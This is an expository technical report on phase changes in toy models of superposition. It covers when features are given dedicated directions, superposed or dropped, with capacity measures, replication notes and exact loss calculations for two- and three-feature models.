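# Phase changes between dedicated, superposed and dropped feature representations

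## The toy model and the three outcomes for a feature

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer. Researchers often find that a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a picture or the gender of a word, corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. They call such a property a feature. A layer with m activations has an m-dimensional space, which has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number n of features worth representing can be much larger. A network can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

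In small models built to study this problem, a feature has three possible outcomes. The network may give it a dedicated direction, at right angles to every other feature's direction. It may superpose the feature, so that its direction overlaps with others. Or it may drop the feature and output a constant in its place. The outcome depends mainly on how rarely features occur and how much each one counts in the training objective, and it can switch abruptly as either quantity changes. A phase diagram maps the outcomes over these two quantities, as a chart of pressure and temperature shows where water is ice, liquid or steam.

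Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, drew diagrams of this kind while trying to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. They assume that representations are linear, meaning that if several features are active at once, with values x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where W_i is the vector belonging to feature i. Once more than m of these vectors are nonzero, some of them must overlap. A reading along W_1 then also includes part of any other active feature whose vector overlaps with W_1, an error called interference.

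There is no settled definition of a feature in a real network, and Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing firmly to any. The question doesn't arise in their toy model, where the features are the input variables.

### The model

The input x has n entries. Each entry x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The activation probability is p = 1 − S, and in most experiments it is the same for every feature. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input into m hidden activations, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

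h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Column i of W is the vector W_i that represents feature i. For a single output, the second line becomes x′_j = ReLU(Σ_i (W_j·W_i) x_i + b_j), so the network's behaviour depends only on the lengths of the vectors, the angles between them and the biases b.

Using W twice makes clear which direction represents a feature. In the linear version of the problem, it also does not raise the minimum loss, a standard result that *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU set small amounts of noise to zero. A positive bias supplies the constant output for a dropped feature. If W_i = 0, the output x′_i does not depend on the input, and the best constant is the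 feature's mean, p/2.

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with a weight I_i on each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. Multiplying every importance by the same positive number rescales the loss and leaves the best W unchanged, so only the ratios matter. When one feature's importance varies and the others all share the same importance, its relative importance v is its importance divided by that shared value.

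### Measuring the outcome

Two numbers per feature distinguish the outcomes. The first is the length |W_i|, which is close to 1 for a represented feature and close to 0 for a dropped one. The second is the overlap Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The overlap is zero when no other feature has a component along W_i. When it is 1 or more, the other features together can activate that direction as strongly as feature i does.

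Elhage and colleagues show how the outcomes depend on sparsity with an example of five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense (almost always active), the two most important ones get dedicated directions and the other three are not represented. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, each pair sharing one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth is still not represented. At 90%, all five are represented, arranged as a pentagon.

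Larger versions behave similarly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a run with 32 features, 8 hidden dimensions and 95% sparsity, in which each feature had 0.9 times the importance of the one before. The trained network represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10, whose columns of W were near zero. Features can also be dropped when all are equally important. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which treats this case, the lowest-loss solution leaves some of them out at some widths and sparsities.

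The two measurements combine into one, the capacity of a feature:

C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

Here the sum includes j = i. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) introduced this form in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and read it as the fraction of a dimension that feature i uses. It equals the "dimensionality" D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)² that Elhage and colleagues had defined earlier. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this in one step by multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by |W_i|², which turns the unit vector in the denominator into W_i. The denominator of D_i is |W_i|² plus the overlap defined above, so capacity is squared length divided by the sum of squared length and overlap.

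For a dedicated feature, every term with j ≠ i is zero, so C_i = |W_i|⁴/|W_i|⁴ = 1 for any nonzero length. For an antipodal pair in one dimension, W = (1, −1), each feature has C_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For a dropped feature with W_i exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0. This matches the usual limit, because as a vector shrinks, the numerator falls with the fourth power of its length and the denominator usually only with the second. The exception is a tiny vector orthogonal to all the others, which has capacity 1 although the network hardly represents it. This is a reason to look at length as well as capacity.

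Scherlis and colleagues prove that capacities add up to at most m. In the five-feature example, where m is 2, they add up to exactly 2 in all three arrangements. Two features have capacity 1 in the first, four have capacity 1/2 in the second, and five have capacity 2/5 in the third, which is a regular pentagon.

Capacity describes geometry and is a poor measure of how accurately the network recovers a feature. For uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between x_i and entry i of WᵀWx, the network's output before the bias and the ReLU are applied. The ReLU can make the estimate of x_i much more accurate.

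### Benefit against interference

Without the ReLU the model is linear, x′ = WᵀWx + b, and its expected loss is proportional to

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from earlier work on linear networks. The first sum captures the benefit of representing features, because each term falls from I_i to zero as the feature's vector grows from length 0 to length 1. The second captures interference, and any overlap between vectors, positive or negative, increases the loss. With the data described above, the constant of proportionality is the variance of one feature, p/3 − p²/4, once the bias has accounted for the mean. Sparsity therefore rescales the linear loss without changing which W is best.

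The best W keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The outputs of WᵀW lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. If P_j is the squared length of the part of feature j's unit vector that lies in this subspace, the squared error on that feature is at least 1 − P_j. Each P_j is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most m. The loss is therefore at least Σ_j I_j (1 − P_j), which is smallest when P_j is 1 for the m most important features and 0 for the others. Dedicated unit vectors achieve this minimum, which equals the summed importance of the dropped features.

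With two equally important features and one dimension, dropping one feature, W = (1, 0), gives a loss of 1. The antipodal pair W = (1, −1) gives a loss of 2, because it represents both features but each interferes with the other. Sharing the dimension with W = (1/√2, 1/√2) gives a loss of 1, the same as dropping a feature. In a linear model, sharing can match dropping when importances are equal, but it can never do better.

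This is a special case of the well-known fact, recalled by Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, that the best linear network of this type projects its data onto the top principal directions, along which the data vary most. The principal directions line up with single features here only because the features are independent. If features are correlated, one feature's activity carries information about another, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can then help the reconstruction. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) describes training runs that start from large weights and get stuck before reaching the linear optimum.

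Restoring the ReLU changes the second sum. The expected loss splits according to how many features are active on an input, and for rare features the inputs with none or one dominate. On an empty input the only possible error comes from positive biases. On an input where feature i alone is active, with value 1, the losses added up over all i are

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

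The two forces are the same as before, but the interference now passes through a ReLU. Suppose W_j·W_i is negative, b_j is zero, and feature j is inactive. Feature i then pushes output j below zero, and the ReLU returns zero, which is the correct value. Negative interference therefore adds no error on such inputs. Positive interference still adds error unless a negative bias pulls it below zero, and that bias also shrinks the output when feature j is active.

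The antipodal pair W = (1, −1) with zero bias lets one dimension represent two features exactly, provided they are not both active. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the output (0.8, 0), and the input (0, 0.8) gives h = −0.8 and the output (0, 0.8). When both features are active, they interfere. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features. Both are active with probability p², while exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, that is 1% of inputs compared with 18%.

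Shi and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p. The antipodal pair errs on both features when both are active, so its expected error is 2p², which is lower when p is below 1/2. If the network instead outputs the dropped feature's mean, as the bias allows, the error of storing one feature falls to p(1 − p) and the threshold moves to p = 1/3. Sharing requires the ReLU in both versions, because the best linear reading of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. This fraction equals each feature's capacity in the pair.

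Capacity squares the inner products, so negative overlap, which the ReLU can zero out, counts the same as positive overlap, which it passes through. This matters when features are dense. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly. He found a further solution near W = (1/√2, 1/√2) when sparsity is low and both features are important. Each output is then the average of the two inputs, which he called the "confused feature" regime. Both features have capacity 1/2 and count as superposed by the measurements above, but they can't be told apart from the outputs.

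### What "phase change" means here

Elhage and colleagues call the switches between dedicated, superposed and dropped representations phase changes, using the term for any discontinuous change. Physicists usually use it more narrowly. In a system with finitely many parts at a fixed temperature above zero, every thermodynamic quantity varies smoothly, as Hohm (2026) explains in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*. True discontinuities appear only in the limit of infinite size, and a model with two features is far from that limit. Even the freezing of a bucket of water, which has about 10²⁵ molecules, is strictly a very steep but smooth change.

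The best arrangement can still change abruptly, because it is whichever one has the lowest error. In the 0-or-1 example, with the dropped feature set to 0, the lowest error is 2p² up to p = 1/2 and p beyond it. The two curves meet at p = 1/2, so the lowest error does not jump there, but its slope falls suddenly from 2 to 1. The best arrangement switches at the same point, and the second feature's capacity goes from 1/2 to 0 with nothing in between. Both curves are smooth, so the break comes from switching between them, and two features are enough to produce it.

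Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, make this precise for neural networks in general. They treat the lowest achievable loss as the counterpart of the free energy, which physicists use to classify phase transitions. The correspondence is exact in the limit of zero temperature, where random fluctuations vanish and only the minimum counts, and it holds for networks of any size. A transition is first-order if the slope of the lowest loss jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps. They also prove that the lowest loss of a network of finite depth cannot jump. They attribute jumps in the loss of trained networks to training runs caught in local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves.

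A first-order change in a phase diagram of features therefore happens where the losses of two distinct arrangements cross, and the best solution jumps from one to the other, as in the example above. In a continuous transition, there is only one arrangement near the boundary, and it changes gradually. A feature's capacity might shrink steadily to zero and then stay there, so that its slope changes abruptly at the boundary but its value does not jump. Ziyin and Ueda found both kinds of transition in linear networks trained with a penalty on large weights. With one hidden layer, the weights of the best solution shrank continuously to zero as the penalty rose to about 0.45. With two hidden layers, they dropped to zero from a nonzero size at a penalty of about 0.15.

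The two kinds also require different care in experiments. At a first-order boundary, both arrangements have the same loss, and close to the boundary the worse one often remains a local minimum where training can end. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that a diagram measured from trained networks records the solutions that training reached, which may not have the lowest loss.

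## Phase diagrams measured in trained two- and three-feature models

The first hints of abrupt switching came from networks that Elhage and colleagues trained with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. Feature i had importance 0.7^i, so each feature counted 30% less than the one before, and the first counted almost 900 times as much as the last. They trained a linear network and a series of ReLU networks on increasingly sparse data, with the activation probability p falling from 1 to 0.001, and recorded the length and overlap of every feature.

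As expected, the linear network kept only the five most important features, each with a dedicated direction. At p = 1 the ReLU network did the same. As features became rarer, the ReLU network represented more than five, with the additional features in antipodal pairs. The less important features paired first, and the most important ones kept their dedicated directions until p was lower.

Five dimensions hold at most ten features in antipodal pairs, so a network that represents more than ten needs other arrangements. At high sparsity, all the represented features overlapped with others. Some overlaps were now positive, and some biases were now negative. A larger run with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9^i showed essentially the same pattern.

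These runs do not isolate what makes a feature switch. Lowering p changes all 20 features at once, and the features affect one another. If the seventh feature goes from dropped to superposed, its own rarity may be the cause, or more important features may have rearranged and freed part of a dimension. Each feature's importance also stays fixed throughout the sweep. Comparing features of different importance at one value of p doesn't solve the problem, because the features they compete with also differ.

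### Two features in one dimension

The smallest model with more features than hidden dimensions has two features and one hidden dimension, so W consists of two numbers. Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the relative importance v of the second, which they call the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10. They varied sparsity, which was the same for both features, on the other axis.

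The paper gives the range of this second axis as a sparsity from 1.0 to 0.01. These numbers only make sense as values of p = 1 − S, because at S = 1 every input would be zero and the network would have nothing to learn. The labels on the 20-feature runs also give 1 − S. The diagram therefore extends from features that are always active to features active on 1% of inputs.

For each point in the diagram, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the results of the other nine. If two or more of the ten end in a poor solution, at least one of those stays in the average. In a later experiment with five features in two dimensions, where training was harder, they kept only the run with the lowest loss.

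The paper does not specify which quantities were averaged, but they can't sensibly have been the weights. W and −W produce identical outputs, so a mixture of the two would average to near zero even if every network had learned the same solution. Averaging works for quantities that don't depend on the sign of W, such as length and overlap.

The diagram has v on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis. Along the line p = 0.3, the network drops the extra feature at the left end (v = 0.1) and uses its one dimension for the first feature, as in W = (1, 0). Around v = 1, it superposes the two as an antipodal pair, W = (1, −1). At the right end (v = 10), it gives the extra feature a dedicated direction, W = (0, 1), and drops the first.

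The left and right halves of the diagram are mirror images. Only the ratio of the importances matters, so importances of 1 and v are equivalent to 1/v and 1, which is the problem at 1/v with the two features swapped. If the best solution drops the extra feature at some v, it therefore dedicates the dimension to that feature at 1/v. On a logarithmic axis, the superposed region should extend equally far to both sides of v = 1. This symmetry can be used to check a trained diagram, because any asymmetry must come from the training runs.

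Along the vertical line at v = 0.5, the network drops the extra feature when features are dense and represents it in superposition when they are sparse enough. At v = 2, the network gives the extra feature a dedicated direction when features are dense and again uses superposition when they are sparse enough. As sparsity increases, the network therefore starts to represent the less important feature, and the more important one loses its dedicated direction.

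There is no superposed region at the dense end of the diagram, so the extra feature goes straight from dropped to dedicated as v passes 1. As features become rarer, a superposed region opens between the other two and widens. All three regions meet at the tip of the superposed region. This point lies at v = 1 by symmetry, and McGrath calls it the triple point, the name physicists use for the pressure and temperature at which ice, liquid water and steam coexist.

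Elhage and colleagues compared the trained diagram with one calculated from the losses of the three arrangements and saw a phase change in both. The comparison matters because the training procedure alone could produce a boundary in a trained diagram.

### Three features in two dimensions

The second experiment has three features and two hidden dimensions. The first two features are equally important, and the third is now the extra feature. With only two dimensions, W must send at least one direction of the three-dimensional input space to zero. Elhage and colleagues use this lost direction to label the arrangements. For example, W ⊥ (0, 0, 1) means that an input with only the extra feature active leaves no trace in the hidden activations. They consider four arrangements:

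| Lost direction | Extra feature | Other two features |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | Dropped | Both dedicated |
| (1, 0, 0) | Dedicated | One dropped, one dedicated |
| (0, 1, 1) | Superposed | One paired with the extra feature, one dedicated |
| (1, 1, 0) | Dedicated | Paired with each other |

Along the horizontal line at p = 0.3, the best of these arrangements drops the extra feature at v = 0.1 and pairs it with one of the others at v = 0.5. Above v = 1, it gives the extra feature a dedicated direction and pairs the other two. An antipodal pair causes errors in both its members, so pairing the two least important features adds the least loss. The extra feature is one of those two only when v is below 1.

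This differs clearly from the two-feature diagram. With only one dimension, any pair that shares it must include the extra feature, so the superposed region continues well past v = 1. With two dimensions, the other two features can share a dimension instead.

On a vertical line at v = 0.5, the order is the same as before, from dropped when features are dense to superposed when they are sparse. On the line at v = 2, the extra feature always has a dedicated direction, but one of the other two features is dropped when features are dense, and those two form a pair when features are sparse. This change affects what the network can reconstruct, but the colours in the trained diagram do not show it because they describe only the extra feature, which has length 1 and overlap 0 in both cases.

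The calculated diagram leaves out a fifth arrangement, W ⊥ (1, 1, 1), in which all three features share the two dimensions as a triangle. Trained networks can reach this arrangement or a distorted version of it, so agreement between the calculated and trained diagrams is some evidence that the other four arrangements cover most trained results.

Scherlis and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder with six features, again varying the importance of one. With five dimensions, that feature got a dedicated direction once it was important enough. With three dimensions, it sometimes stayed superposed even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other feature.

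The number of dimensions left for the other features may explain this. With five dimensions, dedicating one to the important feature leaves four for the other five features, which fit if two of them form an antipodal pair. With three dimensions, only two are left for the other five. Antipodal pairs can hold only four features in two dimensions, so the network must drop one or pack them more tightly. The model with two features and one dimension resembles the three-dimensional case, because dedicating the dimension to one feature means dropping the other. The width of the superposed region at high importance therefore depends on how well the network can represent the remaining features with one dimension fewer.

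### Sharp and blurred boundaries

Elhage and colleagues report that the extra feature's length and overlap change discontinuously in the two-feature diagram. The boundaries are most blurred around the triple point.

McGrath's analysis of a version without biases explains this blur. Near the triple point, the best weights change smoothly with sparsity, so even perfectly trained networks would produce intermediate colours there. The calculated diagram compares only three fixed choices of W, so it can't show this gradual change and its boundaries are always sharp.

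Blur can also come from averaging over runs. In one dimension, with W = (w_1, w_2), the extra feature's length is |w_2| and its overlap is w_1², provided that w_2 is not exactly zero. The three outcomes then have these values:

- A nearly dropped feature, as in W = (1, −0.01), has length 0.01 and overlap 1.
- A superposed feature, as in W = (1, −1), has length 1 and overlap 1.
- A dedicated feature, as in W = (0, 1), has length 1 and overlap 0.

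Only the length changes between dropped and superposed, and only the overlap changes between superposed and dedicated. Suppose that at a point on the boundary between dropped and superposed, five of the nine networks superpose the extra feature and four nearly drop it. The mean length is then about 0.56 and the mean overlap is 1. Nine identical networks with W = (1, −0.56) would give the same means and the same colour. An averaged diagram can therefore look the same whether every network changes gradually or different runs jump at different places. Plotting each run separately would show which of these happens.

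A diagram can also make a gradual change look abrupt if the change falls between neighbouring grid points, or if the diagram assigns each point one of three solid colours. Elhage and colleagues' continuous colouring avoids the second problem.

The same networks would also appear to start representing the extra feature earlier in a diagram coloured by the feature's length than in one coloured by its capacity. Suppose the feature grows gradually from dropped to superposed, with W = (1, −c) and c rising from 0 to 1. Its length is c, but its capacity is c²/(1 + c²). At c = 0.3, the length is 30% of its final value, while the capacity is about 0.08, a sixth of its final value of 1/2.

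Scherlis and colleagues coloured their diagrams by capacity. In a large region of the autoencoder's diagrams, the capacity of the varied feature stayed close to 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair. A single contour at 0.5 would wander across this plateau because of small variations between trained networks, so they used two contours instead, at 0.47 and 0.53, to mark its edges. Capacity changes more steeply where the two contours are closer together, so their spacing shows sharpness more directly than shades of colour do. Closely spaced contours do not prove that capacity is discontinuous, because a steep continuous change would look the same on a coarse grid.

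### Replications

Several outside researchers repeated the experiments before publication. Elhage and colleagues had discussed early results with them and invited them to comment. The researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a programming error in the original code is unlikely to explain the results they reproduced.

Kshitij Sachan and McGrath each report in their comments that they replicated the phase diagrams. Both also reproduced the experiments at different sparsities, and Sachan reproduced one of the plots for equally important features. Sachan was then a research intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and later co-authored the capacity paper by Scherlis and colleagues.

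Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI also replicated results with little difficulty. They produced plots similar to those from the sparsity sweep and the measurements of each feature's dimensionality, and reproduced an experiment on training over time, in which features jump between distinct dimensionalities. Their comment does not mention the phase diagrams. Two other commenters, Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn, replicated results from the sweep and some of the paper's other experiments. Their work supports the general account of superposition but does not test the boundaries in the diagrams.

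*Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), a reader's blog post, presents a notebook of code written to replicate every plot in the original paper, including the phase diagrams.

These replications used the same model and kind of synthetic data, so they show that the diagrams can be reproduced under those conditions. Sachan also changed the activation function, and the phase diagrams then looked quite different.

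## Exact loss calculations for two and three features

In their calculated diagrams, Elhage and colleagues coloured each point according to which of a few natural choices of W had the lowest expected loss. Small models have only a few patterns of active features, so the expected loss of each choice is a short formula. Comparing these formulas shows where each boundary lies and why there is a jump there.

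### Two features in one dimension

The first feature has importance 1 and the extra feature has importance v. The three candidates are W = (1, 0), which drops the extra feature, W = (0, 1), which drops the first, and the antipodal pair W = (1, −1).

With W = (1, 0) and no bias on the first output, the network reproduces x_1 exactly and outputs the mean of the extra feature, p/2. The remaining error is the feature's variance, which is its mean square minus its squared mean:

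σ² = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Dropping the extra feature therefore costs vσ², and dropping the first costs σ².

A published calculation confirms the contribution of the bias. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a closed formula for the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. One of its cases has six features in two dimensions, with five arranged as a pentagon and the sixth dropped. The loss is 0.06874 if the sixth output is always zero and 0.06180 if it equals the feature's mean, 1/12. The difference, 0.00694, is (1/12)². In the two-feature model, the bias also saves the squared mean, p²/4.

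The antipodal pair with zero biases makes errors only when both features are active. Its outputs are then ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If x_1 is the larger, the first output is too low by x_2. The second output is zero, so it is also too low by x_2. Each feature's error therefore equals the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two values spread evenly between 0 and 1 has density 2(1 − t), so its mean square is

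∫ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

Both features are active with probability p², and the pair costs (1 + v)p²/6.

Sharing beats dropping the extra feature when (1 + v)p²/6 is less than v(p/3 − p²/4). Dividing by p and multiplying by 12 turns this into 2(1 + v)p < 4v − 3vp, or

p < 4v/(2 + 5v).

The same steps show that sharing beats dropping the first feature when

p < 4/(5 + 2v).

Replacing v by 1/v turns one condition into the other, as the symmetry of the problem requires. The two boundaries meet at v = 1 and p = 4/7 ≈ 0.57, which is the triple point of the calculated diagram. At higher p, the network should drop the less important feature.

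At p = 0.3, σ² is 0.0775 and p²/6 is 0.015, which gives these losses:

| v | Drop the extra feature | Antipodal pair | Drop the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0078 | 0.0165 | 0.0775 |
| 0.24 | 0.0186 | 0.0186 | 0.0775 |
| 1 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 | 0.0775 |
| 4.17 | 0.3229 | 0.0775 | 0.0775 |
| 10 | 0.7750 | 0.1650 | 0.0775 |

Sharing gives the lowest loss for v between 0.24 and about 4.17. On the vertical lines v = 0.5 and v = 2, the switch occurs at p = 4/9. At v = 0.1 and v = 10, the edges of the diagram by Elhage and colleagues, it occurs at p = 0.16, so the superposed region should fill the diagram's whole width below that density.

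These positions depend on the distribution of feature values. When features are always 0 or 1, the threshold at v = 1 is p = 1/3, as calculated earlier, because a collision erases both features. With evenly spread values, the average loss from a collision is only half of a feature's mean square (1/6 out of 1/3), so sharing remains worthwhile for denser features.

Without the bias, the network would have to output zero for a dropped feature. The loss from dropping it would then be vp/3, and sharing would give the lowest loss whenever p is below both 2v/(1 + v) and 2/(1 + v). At v = 1, this holds for every p below 1. Most of the dense region without superposition therefore exists because the bias lets the network output a dropped feature's mean.

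### Why the change is first-order

For fixed weights and biases, the loss is E_1 + vE_2, where E_1 and E_2 are the expected squared errors on the first feature and the extra feature. Each choice of weights and biases therefore gives a straight line in v with slope E_2. The minimum loss at each v lies on the lowest line there, and the slope of that line is the extra feature's error in the best solution.

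At p = 0.3, the slope of the lowest loss with respect to v is 0.0775 while the network drops the extra feature. The slope falls to 0.015 at v = 0.24, where the features begin to share the dimension, and to zero at v = 4.17, where the extra feature begins to occupy it alone. The lowest loss is continuous, but its slope jumps at each boundary. Elhage and colleagues cite this discontinuity in the derivative as confirmation that the change in their calculated model is first-order.

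The same happens along the other axis. At v = 1, the loss of the pair rises with p at a rate of 2p/3, and the loss from dropping a feature rises at a rate of 1/3 − p/2. At p = 4/7, these rates are about 0.38 and 0.05.

The argument about slopes applies to any set of weights, including the full set available to a network. The lowest loss has a kink in v exactly when the extra feature's error jumps in the true best solution. It remains uncertain whether the error still jumps when the weights are free. Choosing the lowest-loss solution from a short list always produces jumps, even if the true optimum changes smoothly from one solution to the next.

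### Letting the extra feature's weight vary

The calculation in this subsection is original to this report. It tests the boundary between dropped and superposed by setting W = (1, −w) with zero biases and letting w vary from 0 to 1. For small p, comparing the fixed candidates gives a boundary near v = p/2, so it is convenient to write v = αp and hold α constant as p shrinks.

Two kinds of input contribute at order p²:

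- When only the extra feature is active, the output for it is w²x_2 and the mean squared error is (1 − w²)²/3. Such inputs have probability close to p, and the feature's importance is αp, so the contribution is αp²(1 − w²)²/3.
- When both features are active, the output for the first is ReLU(x_1 − wx_2). This is too low by wx_2, or by x_1 if x_1 is smaller, since the output can't go below zero. For a given t = wx_2, averaging over x_1 gives a mean squared error of t² − 2t³/3. Averaging over x_2 then gives w²/3 − w³/6, and such inputs have probability p².

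The extra feature's own error in a collision is of order p³, because its importance is already of order p. Adjusting the biases or the first weight also changes the minimum only at order p³ or beyond. A positive overlap between the features would be much worse, as it would cause errors on the first feature whenever the extra feature is active alone. The loss divided by p² is therefore

f(w) = α(1 − w²)²/3 + w²/3 − w³/6.

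At w = 0 this equals α/3, the loss from dropping the extra feature. At w = 1 it equals 1/6, the loss from the full antipodal pair, so the two fixed candidates have equal loss at α = 1/2.

With w free, the tie comes earlier. At α = (2 + √2)/8 ≈ 0.427, the formula rearranges to

f(w) − f(0) = (α/3) w² (w − w*)², with w* = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

The right-hand side is zero at w = 0 and w = w*, and positive between them. These two points are separate minima with the same loss, so the best w jumps from 0 to about 0.59 as α passes 0.427. It then grows gradually, reaching 0.75 at α = 1/2 and about 0.92 at α = 1.

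The jump is therefore real for sparse features, although the fixed candidates make it look larger than it is. The extra feature's capacity, w²/(1 + w²), jumps from 0 to about 0.26 and then rises smoothly to 1/2. The slope of the loss with respect to α falls from 1/3 to 0.14, whereas with the fixed candidates it would fall to zero.

At the top of the barrier between the two minima, near w = 0.29, the loss is only about 0.7% higher than at the minima. Training could easily stop somewhere in this flat region, and a coarse grid of points could make the jump and the gradual growth after it look like a single smooth change.

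The jump comes from the cubic term, −w³/6, which the ReLU produces. If the first output could go below zero in a collision, its error would always be wx_2, and the cubic term would disappear. The best w² would then be zero up to α = 1/2 and 1 − 1/(2α) beyond it, so it would grow from zero without a jump. Because the ReLU stops the output at zero, the extra feature can reduce the first output by at most its whole value. This limit lowers the loss only slightly when w is small and more as w grows, so a moderately large weight can give a lower loss than either zero or a very small weight.

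### The exact solution without biases

The expansion covers only rare features, but McGrath's exact solution of the bias-free model, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, holds for any p. He treats the zeros in the data as point masses, so the expected loss splits into one integral for each pattern of active features. He then removes each ReLU by integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive. This gives the loss for every pair of weights, which let him plot the whole loss surface and solve for its minima.

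Many of the minima resemble the three fixed candidates, though their weights can differ in size and, near the triple point, change smoothly with sparsity. Some loss surfaces have two minima, even when W and −W are counted as one solution. Near a transition, training may reach the lower minimum from far fewer starting points than the higher one.

In McGrath's "confused feature" solution, each output is (x_1 + x_2)/2, so the error on each feature is half the difference between the two values. The features are independent and each has variance σ², so their difference has mean square 2σ² and the mean squared error on each feature is σ²/2. At v = 1, the total loss is σ², which equals the loss from dropping one feature and outputting its mean.

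McGrath's model has no bias to output that mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3. The confused solution outputs the average of the two features, which has the correct mean without a bias. At p = 1 and v = 1 its loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping a feature. With unequal importances its loss is (1 + v)σ²/2, the average of the losses from dropping one feature or the other in a model with a bias. In a network with biases, the confused solution therefore never has a lower loss than the better of those two options.

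Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, worked through the equal-importance case of the same bias-free model in a set of slides. The confused solution has both weights at exactly 1/√2. The antipodal solution has weights of opposite sign and equal size, with

w² = (3 + 5S)/(2 + 6S),

where S = 1 − p is the sparsity. This equals 1 in the limit of extreme sparsity and is slightly larger otherwise. At p = 0.3, for example, w² is about 1.05, and the loss is only about 1% below that of W = (1, −1).

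Gerraty found that both solutions are local minima at every sparsity and that their losses cross at S = (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418, or p ≈ 0.582. The best solution jumps from one to the other there, which confirms McGrath's impression that this transition is discontinuous. The fixed candidates with a bias gave nearly the same threshold, p = 4/7 ≈ 0.571, because the confused solution has the same loss as dropping a feature with a bias. Below this threshold in p, the confused solution becomes a poor outcome for training. At p = 0.1 its loss is 0.031, about nine times that of the antipodal pair.

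Neither calculation shows how restoring the biases changes the dense region. If v = 1 and we ignore the ReLU, then for any W of length 1 with the best biases, the errors on the two features are (1 − w_1²)σ² and (1 − w_2²)σ², which add up to σ². Every direction of W is therefore equally good, including the confused solution and both ways of dropping a feature.

The ReLU breaks this tie. Feature values are never negative, so raising a negative output to zero always brings it closer to the true value. With W = (1, 0) or W = (1/√2, 1/√2), no output is ever negative, so the ReLU has no effect. A slight rotation away from either makes some outputs negative, and the loss falls below σ². So neither is a local minimum, and the best solution at v = 1 uses both weights at every p below 1.

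The superposed region therefore continues past p = 4/7 towards denser features, as a strip around v = 1 that narrows as p approaches 1. At p = 0.8, a small rotation of W = (1, 0) towards the antipodal direction lowers the loss once v is above about 0.89. At v = 1, a rotation of 20 degrees with the biases above lowers it by only about 0.7%. Differences of this size are hard to see in a diagram made from trained models, where the strip would look like a blurred boundary between the dropped and dedicated regions.

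### Three features in two dimensions

Adding a third feature and a second dimension requires no new integrals for the four arrangements that Elhage and colleagues compared. The first two features have importance 1, and the third has importance v. Each arrangement combines dedicated features, which add no loss, with either a dropped feature or an antipodal pair.

| Arrangement | Loss | Lowest of the four when |
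|---|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | v(p/3 − p²/4) | v < 1 and p > 4v/(2 + 5v) |
| Pair the extra feature with another | (1 + v)p²/6 | v < 1 and p < 4v/(2 + 5v) |
| Drop one of the other features | p/3 − p²/4 | v > 1 and p > 4/7 |
| Pair the other two features | p²/3 | v > 1 and p < 4/7 |

The boundary between dropping the extra feature and sharing it is the same curve as before, but it now ends at v = 1. Choosing between the two ways of forming a pair means comparing (1 + v)p²/6 with 2p²/6. The common factor p²/6 cancels, so the boundary between a superposed and a dedicated extra feature is v = 1 at every p below 4/7. All four regions meet at v = 1, p = 4/7.

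At p = 0.3, the two boundaries lie at v = 0.24 and v = 1. The extra feature's error falls from 0.0775 to 0.015 at the first boundary and to zero at the second, so both changes are first-order among these candidates. For v > 1, the boundary at p = 4/7 is horizontal because the extra feature has no error on either side, so its importance has no effect.

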